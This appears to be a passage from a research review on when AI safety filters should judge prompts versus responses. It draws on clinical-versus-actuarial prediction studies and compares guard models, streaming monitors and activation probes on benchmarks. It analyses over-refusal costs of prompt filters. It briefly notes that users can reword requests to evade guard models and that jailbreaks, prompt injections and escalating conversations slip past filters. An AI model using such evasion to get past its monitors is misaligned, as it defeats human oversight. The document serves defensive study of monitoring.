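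Grove and colleagues found that clinical predictions did worse relative to statistical formulas when the information included a clinical interview. Experts may fall short of the ideal decision-maker in Good's proof by giving a vivid conversation too much weight. But the studies that included interviews may have differed in other ways from those that did not. The interviews could also have made the experts more accurate while improving the formulas even more, if the formulas made better use of the interviewers' ratings. To learn whether interviews make experts worse, researchers would have to ask the same experts to judge the same people with and without one. It is safer to conclude that an expert with more information can still predict less accurately than a rule with less, as Sarbin's counsellors did with the male students.

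### Why formulas do well

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success. Let y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that a judge gives it. A common penalty for error, the Brier score, is (p − y)². Among all cases with the same recorded facts x, let q_x be the share in which the outcome happens. If the judge gives every such case the same probability, the average penalty is

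$$q_x(1-p)^2 + (1-q_x)p^2 = (p-q_x)^2 + q_x(1-q_x)$$

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q_x, so the best prediction is the frequency of the outcome among cases with the same facts. Any other prediction adds to the penalty, so inconsistent predictions do too, even when they are right on average. For example, if the frequency is 0.3, an expert who predicts 0.2 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday for identical files adds 0.01 to the penalty each time. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the facts are known, and no way of combining the facts can reduce it.

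This has limited force in practice because nobody has the full table of frequencies in advance. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, as Grove and Meehl point out, and 21 produce about two million. Real formulas have to simplify, and they work only if future cases resemble past ones. Only experiments can show whether a simplified formula still beats an expert.

Much of the formula's advantage seems to come from consistency. The psychologist Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from MMPI profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Each equation predicted the true diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. It used the clinician's own faulty weights but applied them the same way every time. The improvement was small, but it has appeared in 15 studies of various tasks.

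People also give facts the wrong weights, although exact weights matter less than choosing sensible facts and adding them up reliably. Grove and Meehl cite much research in which equal or even random weights did remarkably well. In one study from Meehl's book, skilled judges read interview notes and rated several specific factors. A crude index of their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. The judges' overall predictions from the same notes were no better than chance.

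Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy supports a similar conclusion. It used a scale that combined 30 items, some highly speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. The hit rates in Grove and Meehl imply that the scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff were apparently better at supplying the information than at combining it.

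Many experts rarely learn how their predictions turned out, and they might improve if they did. But in another of Goldberg's experiments, judges who got immediate feedback on 861 trials were still much less accurate than an equation that added four scores with equal weights. People who maintain a formula can use the same feedback to correct it, and the formula then applies each correction every time. In an influential 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl attributed the experts' weakness to a poor grasp of the logic of prediction.

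### The broken leg

An expert may know something that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's best-known example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows about the cast should ignore the equation. Each fact like this is too rare for a formula's designers to have included it, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizeable number of cases.

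Experts often use the example to defend overruling a formula. Grove and Meehl reply that the expert and the formula are right equally often when they agree. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, and the studies show that they are not. Experts must therefore be right in at most about half of these disagreements.

Some of these overrides could still be good. Suppose an expert and a formula make opposite yes-or-no predictions in 200 cases. In 20 of them, the expert has spotted the equivalent of a broken leg and is right 18 times. In the other 180, the expert has only weighed the same facts differently and is right 70 times. The expert is then right in 88 cases and the formula in 112. Letting the expert overrule the formula only in the 20 special cases would produce 128 correct predictions.

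It is hard to tell the 20 from the 180. The hip cast is a good reason to overrule the formula because it is nearly certain that the leg is broken and that people in hip casts stay at home. Psychologists are rarely that sure of the facts they use to overrule a formula, or of what those facts predict. Grove and Meehl recommended a high threshold for overrides, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could pick the right cases to override.

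There is some evidence that experts tend to predict less accurately than a formula even when they see its answer first. In a study by Melton, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after interviews of up to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly better. Counsellors who knew the equation's predictions still tended to be less accurate than the equation, though this result was of borderline significance. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) reports the same pattern more generally and suggests that experts put too much weight on their own judgment. However, Melton's weaker counsellors did as well as the good ones once they could use the equation's predictions, so the equation helped them even though they didn't improve on it.

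### How well the result has held up

Much of this research is old, and some of it is poor. A 2021 review by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues covered nine earlier reviews that compared structured tools with unstructured judgment for predicting violence and other offending. Two thirds of the underlying studies were from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used a substitute for an expert's judgment, such as a court's decision, which may depend on much more than risk.

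The team then ran a meta-analysis to address these problems. They registered the plan in advance and included only studies that compared tools and judgments directly. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. This advantage remained after the researchers accounted for risk of bias, so it doesn't depend on the weak older studies.

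A tool can predict better than unstructured judgment and still make many mistakes, though. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*, a 2023 article, argues that courts get too optimistic a picture of modern tools. It says that psychiatrists' assessments of dangerousness lost credibility in the 1970s and 1980s because they produced so many false positives. Modern tools still produce many. Palo Alto University reports a 2012 meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues that covered 24,827 people. On average, only 41% of the people rated high-risk by tools for predicting violent offending went on to offend violently, while low-risk ratings were right 91% of the time. These figures depend partly on the base rate, as they do for AI requests.

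Structured professional judgment, which clinicians developed in the 1990s as a compromise between unaided judgment and formulas, poses a different challenge. The evaluator rates each risk factor on a checklist, then decides on the overall risk without a formula. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* (2019) cites a survey in which 90% of medium-secure psychiatric units in the UK used such tools. According to Palo Alto University, a 2008 survey of 113 studies and a 2011 review of 68 both found that these tools predicted about as well as actuarial ones.

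This contradicts Meehl less clearly than it seems to. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* (2012) points out that these checklists match actuarial tools when researchers add up the items mechanically, which turns the checklist into a formula. A few studies found the evaluator's final judgment more accurate than the total, but in 2012 there were too few comparisons to be confident. Palo Alto University gives more weight to the final judgments, based on the 2008 survey. On either reading, people predict much better when someone has told them which facts to consider. The checklist's structure may supply much of the consistency that unaided experts lack.

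Reported accuracy can also depend on who does the testing. Palo Alto University describes a 2013 analysis in which studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest. AI developers often publish the first tests of their own guard models, so independent tests of those models are worth waiting for too.

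Critics also object that a formula built in one place may fail in another. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula with a 20% advantage could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. They add that the local clinicians also trained somewhere else. Checking a formula locally takes little more than a clerk who counts hits and misses. Recht is more concerned about changes over time. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy declines, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. AI moderation is probably closer to the technology companies' systems, since the requests and the models behind the filter change often.

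Greater accuracy does not always lead to better decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the psychological studies do not justify forcing doctors to follow guidelines. The studies mostly compared predictions of outcomes, such as whether a patient was ill, which reveal little about how well people or statistical rules estimate probabilities. An AI service that blocks requests at a 1% risk of catastrophe needs accurate probability estimates. In the few direct comparisons in medical diagnosis, simple prediction rules have rarely beaten doctors, and the differences seem to come mostly from where each draws the line between sick and healthy.

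### From parole boards to prompts

The first term in the Brier penalty, (p − q_x)², measures how badly a judge uses the available facts, and Meehl's literature is about reducing it. The second, q_x(1 − q_x), measures the uncertainty that those facts leave. In AI screening, waiting for the output changes the available facts, so it can reduce the second term, which none of these studies tried to do. Burgess worked from the records of men whose paroles had already ended, but his count used only facts from before their release. A judge who had read the later arrest records would obviously have predicted better than both the count and the psychiatrists.

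Suppose a prompt has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer. A perfect early score is 0.3, with an average penalty of 0.21. A mediocre late judge, who gives harmful answers a 0.8 probability of being harmful and harmless ones 0.2, has a penalty of only 0.04. But if the chance of a harmful answer is 1%, the perfect early score's penalty is about 0.01, lower than the same late judge's. An early score can therefore be more accurate than a late judgment when the prompt leaves little doubt about whether the answer will be harmful and the late judge is poor. The studies of experts and formulas make it plausible that a person skimming transcripts would be a poor judge, but they can't show how often a prompt leaves so little doubt.

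If the model has plainly refused and given no instructions, the response is a "broken leg", a fact that should override almost any score based on the prompt alone. A user's claim to be a nurse is much weaker evidence, because anyone can type it. Human reviewers should also need strong evidence to overturn a filter's verdict. A service could let them do so for a short list of checkable reasons and track how often they are right, though it will rarely learn what would have followed from a request it blocked. Researchers have also compared human approvers with a classifier on agents' actions, a task closer to this problem than predicting parole outcomes.

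Guard models with a fixed threshold are mechanical judges, but they only partly resemble the formulas in these studies. Burgess's count used 21 facts and ignored everything else about a man, while a guard model takes in every word of a request, and nobody can check its reasoning by hand. It may judge identical requests consistently but can give a different verdict when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. People who want a harmful answer can look for the phrasing that works, much as patients can fake answers on a questionnaire. A chatbot that is simply asked "Is this dangerous?" and samples its answer at random is even closer to a clinician.

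An actuarial table is based on what happened to people, whereas most guard models learn from labels that people or other AI models have given to prompts and responses. That makes a guard more like Goldberg's equations, which imitated clinicians and slightly outperformed them. A guard may similarly be more reliable than its individual labellers because it smooths out their inconsistencies. But if the labellers all wrongly treat questions about poisons as sinister, the guard will probably learn to do the same.

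Wittman's scale and the interview ratings suggest another way to screen requests. A service could have a model or a reviewer answer specific questions, such as whether the request names a target, asks for quantities or mentions avoiding detection, and then combine the answers by a fixed rule instead of asking for one overall verdict. Developers could also use this method after the output exists, adding questions about the response. It is uncertain whether it would beat a modern guard model, since a large classifier can learn combinations that a short checklist misses. People would still have to decide which harms to look for and to investigate misuse that fits no category. Meehl considered expertise indispensable for open-ended problems like these, and claimed an advantage for formulas only where there were few possible answers.

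## Experiments that judge the prompt, part of the response, and all of it

Mishra and colleagues measured how much seeing the response helps by giving the same classifiers the prompt alone, then increasingly long parts of the response, and finally all of it.

### How often a harmful request gets a harmful answer

They put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful, some are ordinary requests, and others are prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its instructions. An AI judge labelled the responses. After dropping 56 unclear cases, the researchers had 41,944 pairs of prompt and response, of which 1,535 (3.66%) had harmful responses.

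The source datasets label 53% of the prompts malicious. Those labels agreed with the response labels on only 50.46% of pairs, mostly because prompts labeled malicious got safe responses. The published totals imply that only about 35 to 60 harmful responses followed a prompt labeled benign. A filter that blocked exactly the prompts labeled malicious would therefore prevent about 97% of the harmful responses, but only about 7% of the responses it prevented would be harmful.

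Some of those needless blocks would barely affect users, because the model would have refused anyway. Users lose more when the model would have offered something useful, like the advice about the user's own network in the Wi-Fi example. Mishra and colleagues count both refusals and useful answers as safe, so their figures measure how often a prompt filter disagrees with the outcome but not how much help it withholds.

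The mixture of prompts probably widens the gap too. Of the 3,178 malicious prompts, 2,658 came from collections of injections, and a model can obey an injection without writing anything dangerous. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs, and the prompt and response labels agree in 79% of them. A filter that matched the prompt labels perfectly would stop a harmful response in 68% of its blocks, compared with 7% in the other corpus. But Li and colleagues got many of their harmful responses from a model without the usual safety training, so harmful requests succeeded far more often than they would on most services. Neither dataset shows what share of harmful requests succeed in ordinary traffic.

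Very few harmful responses followed harmless prompts in either dataset, which is encouraging for prompt filters, but both datasets consist of single prompts and their responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes cases that such data would mostly leave out, including conversations that escalate slowly and web pages with hidden instructions for the model. It also mentions a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer becomes instructions for making a poison after several paragraphs. A filter that examines only the latest prompt has little chance of catching these.

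### The most a prompt can reveal

Only 509 of the 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Of these, 159 did so from just one model and 18 from all seven. Suppose a filter used these results to block exactly those 509 prompts, but had to give each prompt the same verdict for every model. It would stop 509 × 7 = 3,563 responses, of which 1,535 are harmful, so its precision would be 43%.

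| Prompts blocked for all seven models | Responses blocked | Of which harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 509 that worked on any model | 3,563 | 1,535 | 43% | 100% |
| The 350 that worked on two or more | 2,450 | 1,376 | 56% | 90% |
| The 18 that worked on all seven | 126 | 126 | 100% | 8% |

A filter that catches everything can have a precision of at most 43%, but a filter that accepts some misses can exceed that. The counts also limit the AUPRC. Even in the pattern most favourable to the filter, if each of the remaining 332 prompts worked on either two models or six, its AUPRC could not be higher than about 0.81.

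A filter for one particular model would have a different ceiling. Gemma 3 27B gave harmful responses to 6.19% of the prompts (about 370), and Qwen 2.5 14B to 1.5% (about 90). Blocking the same 509 prompts would be right about 73% of the time for Gemma and 18% for Qwen. A developer could avoid some of these mistakes by fitting the filter to the model or using the model's internal state. It is unclear how many, because each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

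### The same classifiers with and without the response

Mishra and colleagues retrained five classifiers on prompts together with full responses, then tested each one on 6,998 pairs with and without the response.

| Retrained classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, with response | Precision, prompt alone | Precision, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 46.5% | 64.4% |
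| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7.1% | 74.9% |

Every classifier caught more harmful responses, with higher precision, when it was given the response as well as the prompt. From the prompts alone, DeBERTa-v3 caught about 152 of the 249 harmful responses and raised about 175 false alarms. With the responses added, it caught 188 and raised 104 false alarms.

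The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers trained no classifier on prompts alone, so the prompt-only scores come from classifiers missing part of the input they were trained to use. Llama Guard's AUPRC fell the most without the response, almost to the level of random scores, although the other four classifiers' results show that the prompts contain useful information. A classifier trained only on prompts would probably narrow the gap. But if the test pairs resemble the whole corpus, it could not match Llama Guard's 0.885, because no filter that gives one verdict per prompt can score above about 0.81.

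In the same experiment, the original Llama Guard had an AUPRC of only 0.252 even with the full response. The four other classifiers, once retrained, scored higher from the prompt alone. Retraining had taught them this corpus's definition of harm, which differed from the one the original Llama Guard used. A service whose response guard is poorly matched to its definition of harm might therefore gain more from retraining a prompt filter than from waiting for the output, though retraining the response guard would help even more.

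These results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. All seven models that answered the prompts are fairly small, and stronger models may fail mainly on subtler requests, which would make danger harder to predict from the prompt. The results also depend on one AI judge, since people checked only 1,050 of its labels.

### Guard models scored on prompts and on responses

Many benchmarks test the same guard model on both prompts and responses. Lenin and colleagues collected published results for 14 guards, and all 14 had a higher average F1 on English prompts than on English responses. WildGuard scored 85.8 on prompts and 81.4 on responses, Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4 and 70.5, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 88.1 and 80.9.

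The higher scores for early judgments don't show that those judgments are more accurate, because the scores measure different tasks. A flag on a harmful prompt counts as correct even if the model would have refused. The datasets and base rates also differ. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 92 if half the cases are harmful, but only 84 if a sixth are, as in one widely used set of responses.

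Miss rates also suggest that responses are harder to classify, and they do not depend on the base rate in this way. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the original Llama Guard missed 40.5% of harmful prompts and 58.2% of harmful responses on public benchmarks. Two other older guards also missed a larger share of the responses. But even when a guard recognises harmful prompts well, those prompts can be poor predictors of what the model will write.

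Benchmarks also differ more in which prompts they label harmful than in which responses they do. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with a middle label, "controversial", which a service can treat as either safe or unsafe. For the largest model, treating it as unsafe instead of safe changed F1 by 12 to 15 points on three of seven prompt benchmarks, raising it on one and lowering it on the other two. On responses, no benchmark score changed by more than about 6 points. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts safe because the model may answer them safely, while others label them unsafe to stop the risk at its source. If so, part of a prompt filter's apparent error is a disagreement about policy, which more computing power will not remove.

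Extra computing may help more with prompts than with responses, but the evidence is thin. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared guards that handle both text and images. On responses, a guard that gave its verdict immediately averaged an F1 of 77.3, while one that wrote out its reasoning first averaged 76.6. The immediate guard was also about 150 times faster. On prompts, the two reasoning guards scored 78.7 and 77.4, and the fast one scored 75.9. Na's explanation is that a response usually contains direct evidence of harm, while a prompt may require the guard to work out the user's intent. But most of the difference on prompts came from images, and on text the gap was less than a point.

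The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench test how often models refuse safe requests that only look unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes XSTest as 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Artificial Analysis gives guard models these prompts without any response, so its test covers only early scores. Such benchmarks leave out the needless blocks that Mishra and colleagues studied, in which the prompt has a malicious label but the answer would have been safe, so a prompt filter could score perfectly on XSTest and still block thousands of these prompts.

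### Stopping partway through

A service can also judge a request after seeing only part of the response. Mishra and colleagues gave their retrained classifiers the first 10% of each response, then 20%, and so on. With 30% of the text, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 at 30%. The other four classifiers made most of their improvement within the first 10%, which may often be enough to show whether the model is refusing or complying.

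Mishra and colleagues never ran these classifiers as a live monitor that repeatedly decides whether to stop the response. Li and colleagues tested live monitoring, and their results were less encouraging for ordinary classifiers. They trained a guard model with 7 billion parameters on complete responses, then had it classify each response after every new token and stop the response once it had been classified as harmful a fixed number of times (at most ten). The guard's F1, averaged over harmful and harmless responses, fell from 92.8 to 78.6, and it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless responses. Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments, because false alarms add up over hundreds of classifications, whereas Mishra and colleagues scored each length separately.

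Training on partial text solved most of this problem. Li and colleagues labelled individual words in their 29,000 responses and trained a second guard of the same size to classify each token as it arrived. It reached an F1 of 97.5 after an average of 18% of the response, and it caught more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30%. An operator can also set how many harmful tokens the guard must detect before it flags a response. Raising that number from one to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%.

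Those figures come from data in which 44% of the responses are harmful. The guard caught 97.2% of harmful responses and wrongly stopped about 2.3% of harmless ones. With the same rates, its precision would fall from 97% to about 62% in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.66% of responses are harmful. False alarms would be a greater problem for *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that checks after each sentence. On one test set, it caught 89.75% of unsafe outputs within two sentences and 99.81% within six. But its average false positive rate on safe outputs was 7.41%. If 3.66% of responses were harmful, only about a third of its stops would be correct, even if it caught every harmful response.

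Some monitors estimate how a response will end instead of looking for text that is already harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Nothing in those words is dangerous yet, but most ways of finishing the sentence are. If x is the prompt, y the text so far, z a possible continuation and h(x, y, z) a judge's score for the finished response, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, the monitor tries to predict

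$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[h(x,y,z)\big]$$

which is the average score over the likely continuations. Before the first word, this is the best possible early score of response harmfulness, such as the 0.3 for risky requests in the earlier example. It moves toward 0 or 1 as the text removes the uncertainty. To produce training targets, the researchers had four language models complete each partial response four times and averaged the judge's scores. The monitor therefore learns what typical models would write next, which may differ from what the model in front of it will write.

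On 813 harmful responses, the largest version of this monitor acted before the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%. The comparable streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which looks for the point where the text becomes unsafe, was on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Both raised false alarms on about 4.5% of harmless responses to XSTest prompts. When Kavumba and colleagues trained their monitor on the worst continuation instead of the average, it was on time in 95.1% of cases, but its false alarm rate rose to 6.8%.

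This timing test, though, would give a very high score to a monitor that ignored the response and flagged every alarming prompt at the first word. In 91% of the responses, the first sentence is already harmful, and the test counts any earlier flag as on time. Only the separate test on harmless responses would show the monitor's false alarms.

A test by Lenin and colleagues suggests that one of their own guards relied mostly on the prompt. They made 332 pairs of responses, each with one response that turned harmful partway and one that stayed safe after the same prompt. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. Half of its correct alarms on the harmful responses came at least 40 tokens before the harm began. Nearly 98% of the harmful responses in its training data were harmful from the first token,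 so training did little to teach it to follow the text.

A guard can thus receive the response and still produce what amounts to an early score. To correct this, Lenin and colleagues built about 106,000 new training responses, with matched safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. They then averaged the original guard with a version trained on the new data. Average F1 on six response benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, level with the best guards that wait for the complete response. That comparison somewhat favors the new guard, because the researchers used its predecessor's errors on the same benchmarks to plan the new data. In an earlier round, averaging lowered recall on responses that turned harmful partway, from 72.6% for the version trained only on the corrective data to 47.6%, though it raised overall F1 by almost five points.

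Waiting for the whole response still gave a small advantage when the same developers built both kinds of guard. The largest Qwen3Guard had an average response F1 of 83.6 when it judged complete responses, and its streaming version had 80.4. On responses to XSTest prompts, F1 fell from 92.1 to 87.5, one of the larger drops. Those responses are mostly harmless answers to questions that sound dangerous, and a guard needs to read some of the answer before it can tell whether it is harmful.

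### What partial text costs

In Li and colleagues' data, harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses. If their monitor stops a response after 18% of the text, a user watching the words appear may already have read about a fifth of the harmful words. The damage depends on the content. The first fifth of a poison recipe may be useless, but a single line can reveal someone's home address.

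The service can prevent this exposure by holding text back, which delays the answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the service checks the first 90 tokens, or 30% of a 300-token answer, before showing anything, the user waits 1.8 seconds longer for the first word. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the service has to hold back a fixed number of tokens, which may be most of a short answer and very little of a long one. Holding back only the opening does not help if the harm begins later. For the most severe topics, Lenin and colleagues recommend keeping a short buffer between the model and the screen. With a 50-token buffer, every word appears a second late, but the user sees nothing harmful if the guard reacts within 50 tokens of where the harm begins.

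The guard adds little to the wait. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than even the small model they were paired with needed to write its next token. Stopping harmful responses partway also wastes little text. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, if harmful responses are as long as the others, stopping all of them after 30% of the text discards about 1% of everything the models wrote. A prompt filter would avoid generating that 1%, but it would also block many answers that would have been safe.

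Mishra and colleagues suggest using prompt filters only for the most severe categories of harm and leaving other requests to a monitor that watches the response. Wrongful refusals would then mostly affect users with harmless questions about those severe topics.

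## Predicting from the model's internal state before it answers

Some prompts get a harmful answer from one model and a safe one from another, but a text filter that serves several models can't account for these differences. A model's activations might show which kind of answer is coming, because the model calculates its first word directly from them. By that point the model has already interpreted much of the request, though its activations contain no facts about the request that the text lacks. Randomness in how the model picks its words still limits how accurate any score computed before the first word can be.

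### Linear probes

The simplest tool for finding out what activations contain is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a list of activations h by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the weights by fitting the formula to labelled examples. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so a probe that reads one token's activations in one layer has only 4,097 parameters.

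The labels a probe is trained on determine what it predicts. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes two probes on the open model QwQ-32B. One detects an upcoming refusal and was right in 89% of test cases, and the other detects harmful input and was right in 91%. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks.

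*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) forecasts the activations of the answer itself. The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B answer each of 500,000 prompts four times, averaged the activations over the answers, and trained networks to predict that average from the prompt's activations. The best network explained 88% of the variation between new prompts from the same source, and 76% on a separate collection of prompts that bring out odd behaviour. Much of this variation probably comes from topic and format rather than danger. But for four groups of behaviours, including self-harm and deception, probes applied to the predicted activations did better than probes that used the prompt's activations directly, though some of the gains were small.

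They also found that activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answers of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B almost as well as those models' own activations did. This weakens the case for using a model's own activations. Much of the useful information therefore seems to concern the request, which any capable model can interpret. It is less clear whether this also holds for harmful answers, where models differ a lot.

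### ForeSight's forecast from the first token

To train ForeSight to forecast harmful responses, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer prompts from five safety benchmarks in full, and they recorded the hidden states just after the first token. Three larger models judged each response, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

For each layer, they fitted a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights toward zero. They ranked the layer's activations by the gap between their "harmful" and "harmless" weights, and kept the smallest set that made up 35% of the total. Many of these activations rise and fall together across the training examples, so a clustering algorithm sorted them into between 2 and 20 groups, and each group's average replaced its members. The researchers then weighted each layer by how well its linear classifier had done on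 separate validation data. If F_l is the F1 score for layer l, the weight is

$$w_l = \frac{F_l - F_{\min}}{F_{\max} - F_{\min}}$$

The best layer gets full weight and the worst gets none. Finally, a small neural network uses the weighted averages from all layers to estimate the probability of harm. ForeSight flags the response if that probability is at least 50%. On the HarmEval benchmark, these steps reduced 92,160 activations to 648 numbers and raised F1 from 73.5 to 78.5.

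The table compares ForeSight's F1 with that of the better guard model, Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard. Both guard models received the first ten tokens of each response.

| Benchmark | ForeSight, Llama-3.1-8B | Better guard, Llama-3.1-8B | ForeSight, Qwen3-8B | Better guard, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 65.4 | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 58.2 | 72.0 | 57.7 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 49.3 | 74.5 | 48.2 |
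| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 55.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 69.1 |

ForeSight scored best in every comparison, but unlike the guards, it had the advantage of training on labels from the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues write that the guards also received the prompt, but their published instructions to the guards describe the input as only the start of a reply. The researchers also trained one text classifier, RoBERTa, on the same labels and the first ten tokens. On three of the five Llama benchmarks, its scores are exactly those of a rule that never flags anything, so it apparently learned nothing from a few hundred examples. A stronger text classifier might have come much closer to ForeSight.

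The Qwen3-8B results also rest on very few harmful responses. The model refused so often that the judges unanimously rated only nine responses harmful in each of HarmEval and CatQA, or about one per test set. Requiring the judges to agree removed about a quarter of the Llama responses and 13% of the Qwen ones, and those were probably the hardest to classify.

When Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73 to 52 for Llama and from 77 to 63 for Qwen. Flipping a coin would score close to 50. On the Llama responses, ForeSight's 52 was below the 61.5 that Qwen3Guard averaged without retraining.

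ForeSight needs one generated token, so it is not strictly an early score. This matters little in practice, because generating one token takes almost no computing and the service can hold it back until the check finishes. The detector was less accurate on the hidden states from just before the first token, but Wang and colleagues had not retrained it for that position, so the drop may exaggerate how much the first token helps.

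A forecast this early also lets a service start a different answer instead of refusing. For 25 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Llama, Wang and colleagues tried other first tokens, looking for one with a low risk score. They found one for 21 prompts, and judges rated 17 of the new answers safe. Some would probably have been safe on a second attempt anyway.

### The odds of a refusal

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use the probabilities that a model gives to particular opening phrases. After the model has processed a prompt x, their method calculates how likely it would be to begin with a refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot", and how likely with an agreement, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help". The score is

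$$s(x) = \ell_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ell_{\text{agr}}(x)$$

where each ℓ is the average log-probability per token over a set of refusal or agreement phrases. A score of 1.5 means that the tokens in the refusal phrases are typically about 4.5 times as probable as those in the agreement phrases. The method flags prompts that score above a threshold. Because it reuses the model's work on the prompt, it adds only 3 to 15 milliseconds.

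The phrases have to suit the model. Yang and colleagues use a search algorithm to find the ones that best separate harmful from harmless prompts in a set of a few dozen. On Qwen3-8B, hand-written phrases had an AUROC of 0.30, worse than guessing, while the phrases from the search reached 0.84. Phrases that worked for ordinary chat models worked poorly for reasoning models, and vice versa.

Prefix Probing's average F1 on five benchmarks ranged from 78.6 to 86.1 across eight open models. WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard each averaged 85.6. But all five benchmarks label prompts rather than answers, so these results show that models tend to refuse prompts that people consider harmful. A high Prefix Probing score predicts a probable refusal rather than a harmful answer, so blocking the prompt prevents little harm. Harmful prompts with low scores, such as successful jailbreaks, are more worrying.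 On the one benchmark built around jailbreaks, the three versions of Prefix Probing that Yang and colleagues compared with guard models had F1 scores of 81 to 82, against about 89 for WildGuard.

A forecast of the answer needs two quantities:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) \approx P(\text{harmful request}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{harmful request})$$

If a guard gives a 90% chance that a request is harmful, the chance of a harmful answer is 4.5% if the model would comply 5% of the time, and 54% if it would comply 60% of the time. Prefix Probing could help estimate the chance of compliance, but only roughly, since a reply can open with "Sure" and contain nothing harmful. It makes sense to measure the harmfulness of the request and the chance of compliance separately. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026)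 found that models can lose much of their ability to produce harmful answers and still recognise harmful requests.

### Whether a probe catches what the model misses

The best evidence on how well probes work on unfamiliar wording comes from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 38 detectors on the activations of 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some detectors used activations from the end of the user's request, and others from just before the reply. The test had 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful requests written in slang or with a persuasive justification, and harmless requests containing one or two violent-sounding words.

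On prompts similar to the training data, every detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the request reached only 0.81, even with 2,000 training examples of each kind. Text classifiers trained on the same examples used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text produced by a small separate model. They scored 0.79 and 0.81. Using the activations was therefore almost no better than using the text alone, although the probe did better on prompts with persuasive justifications.

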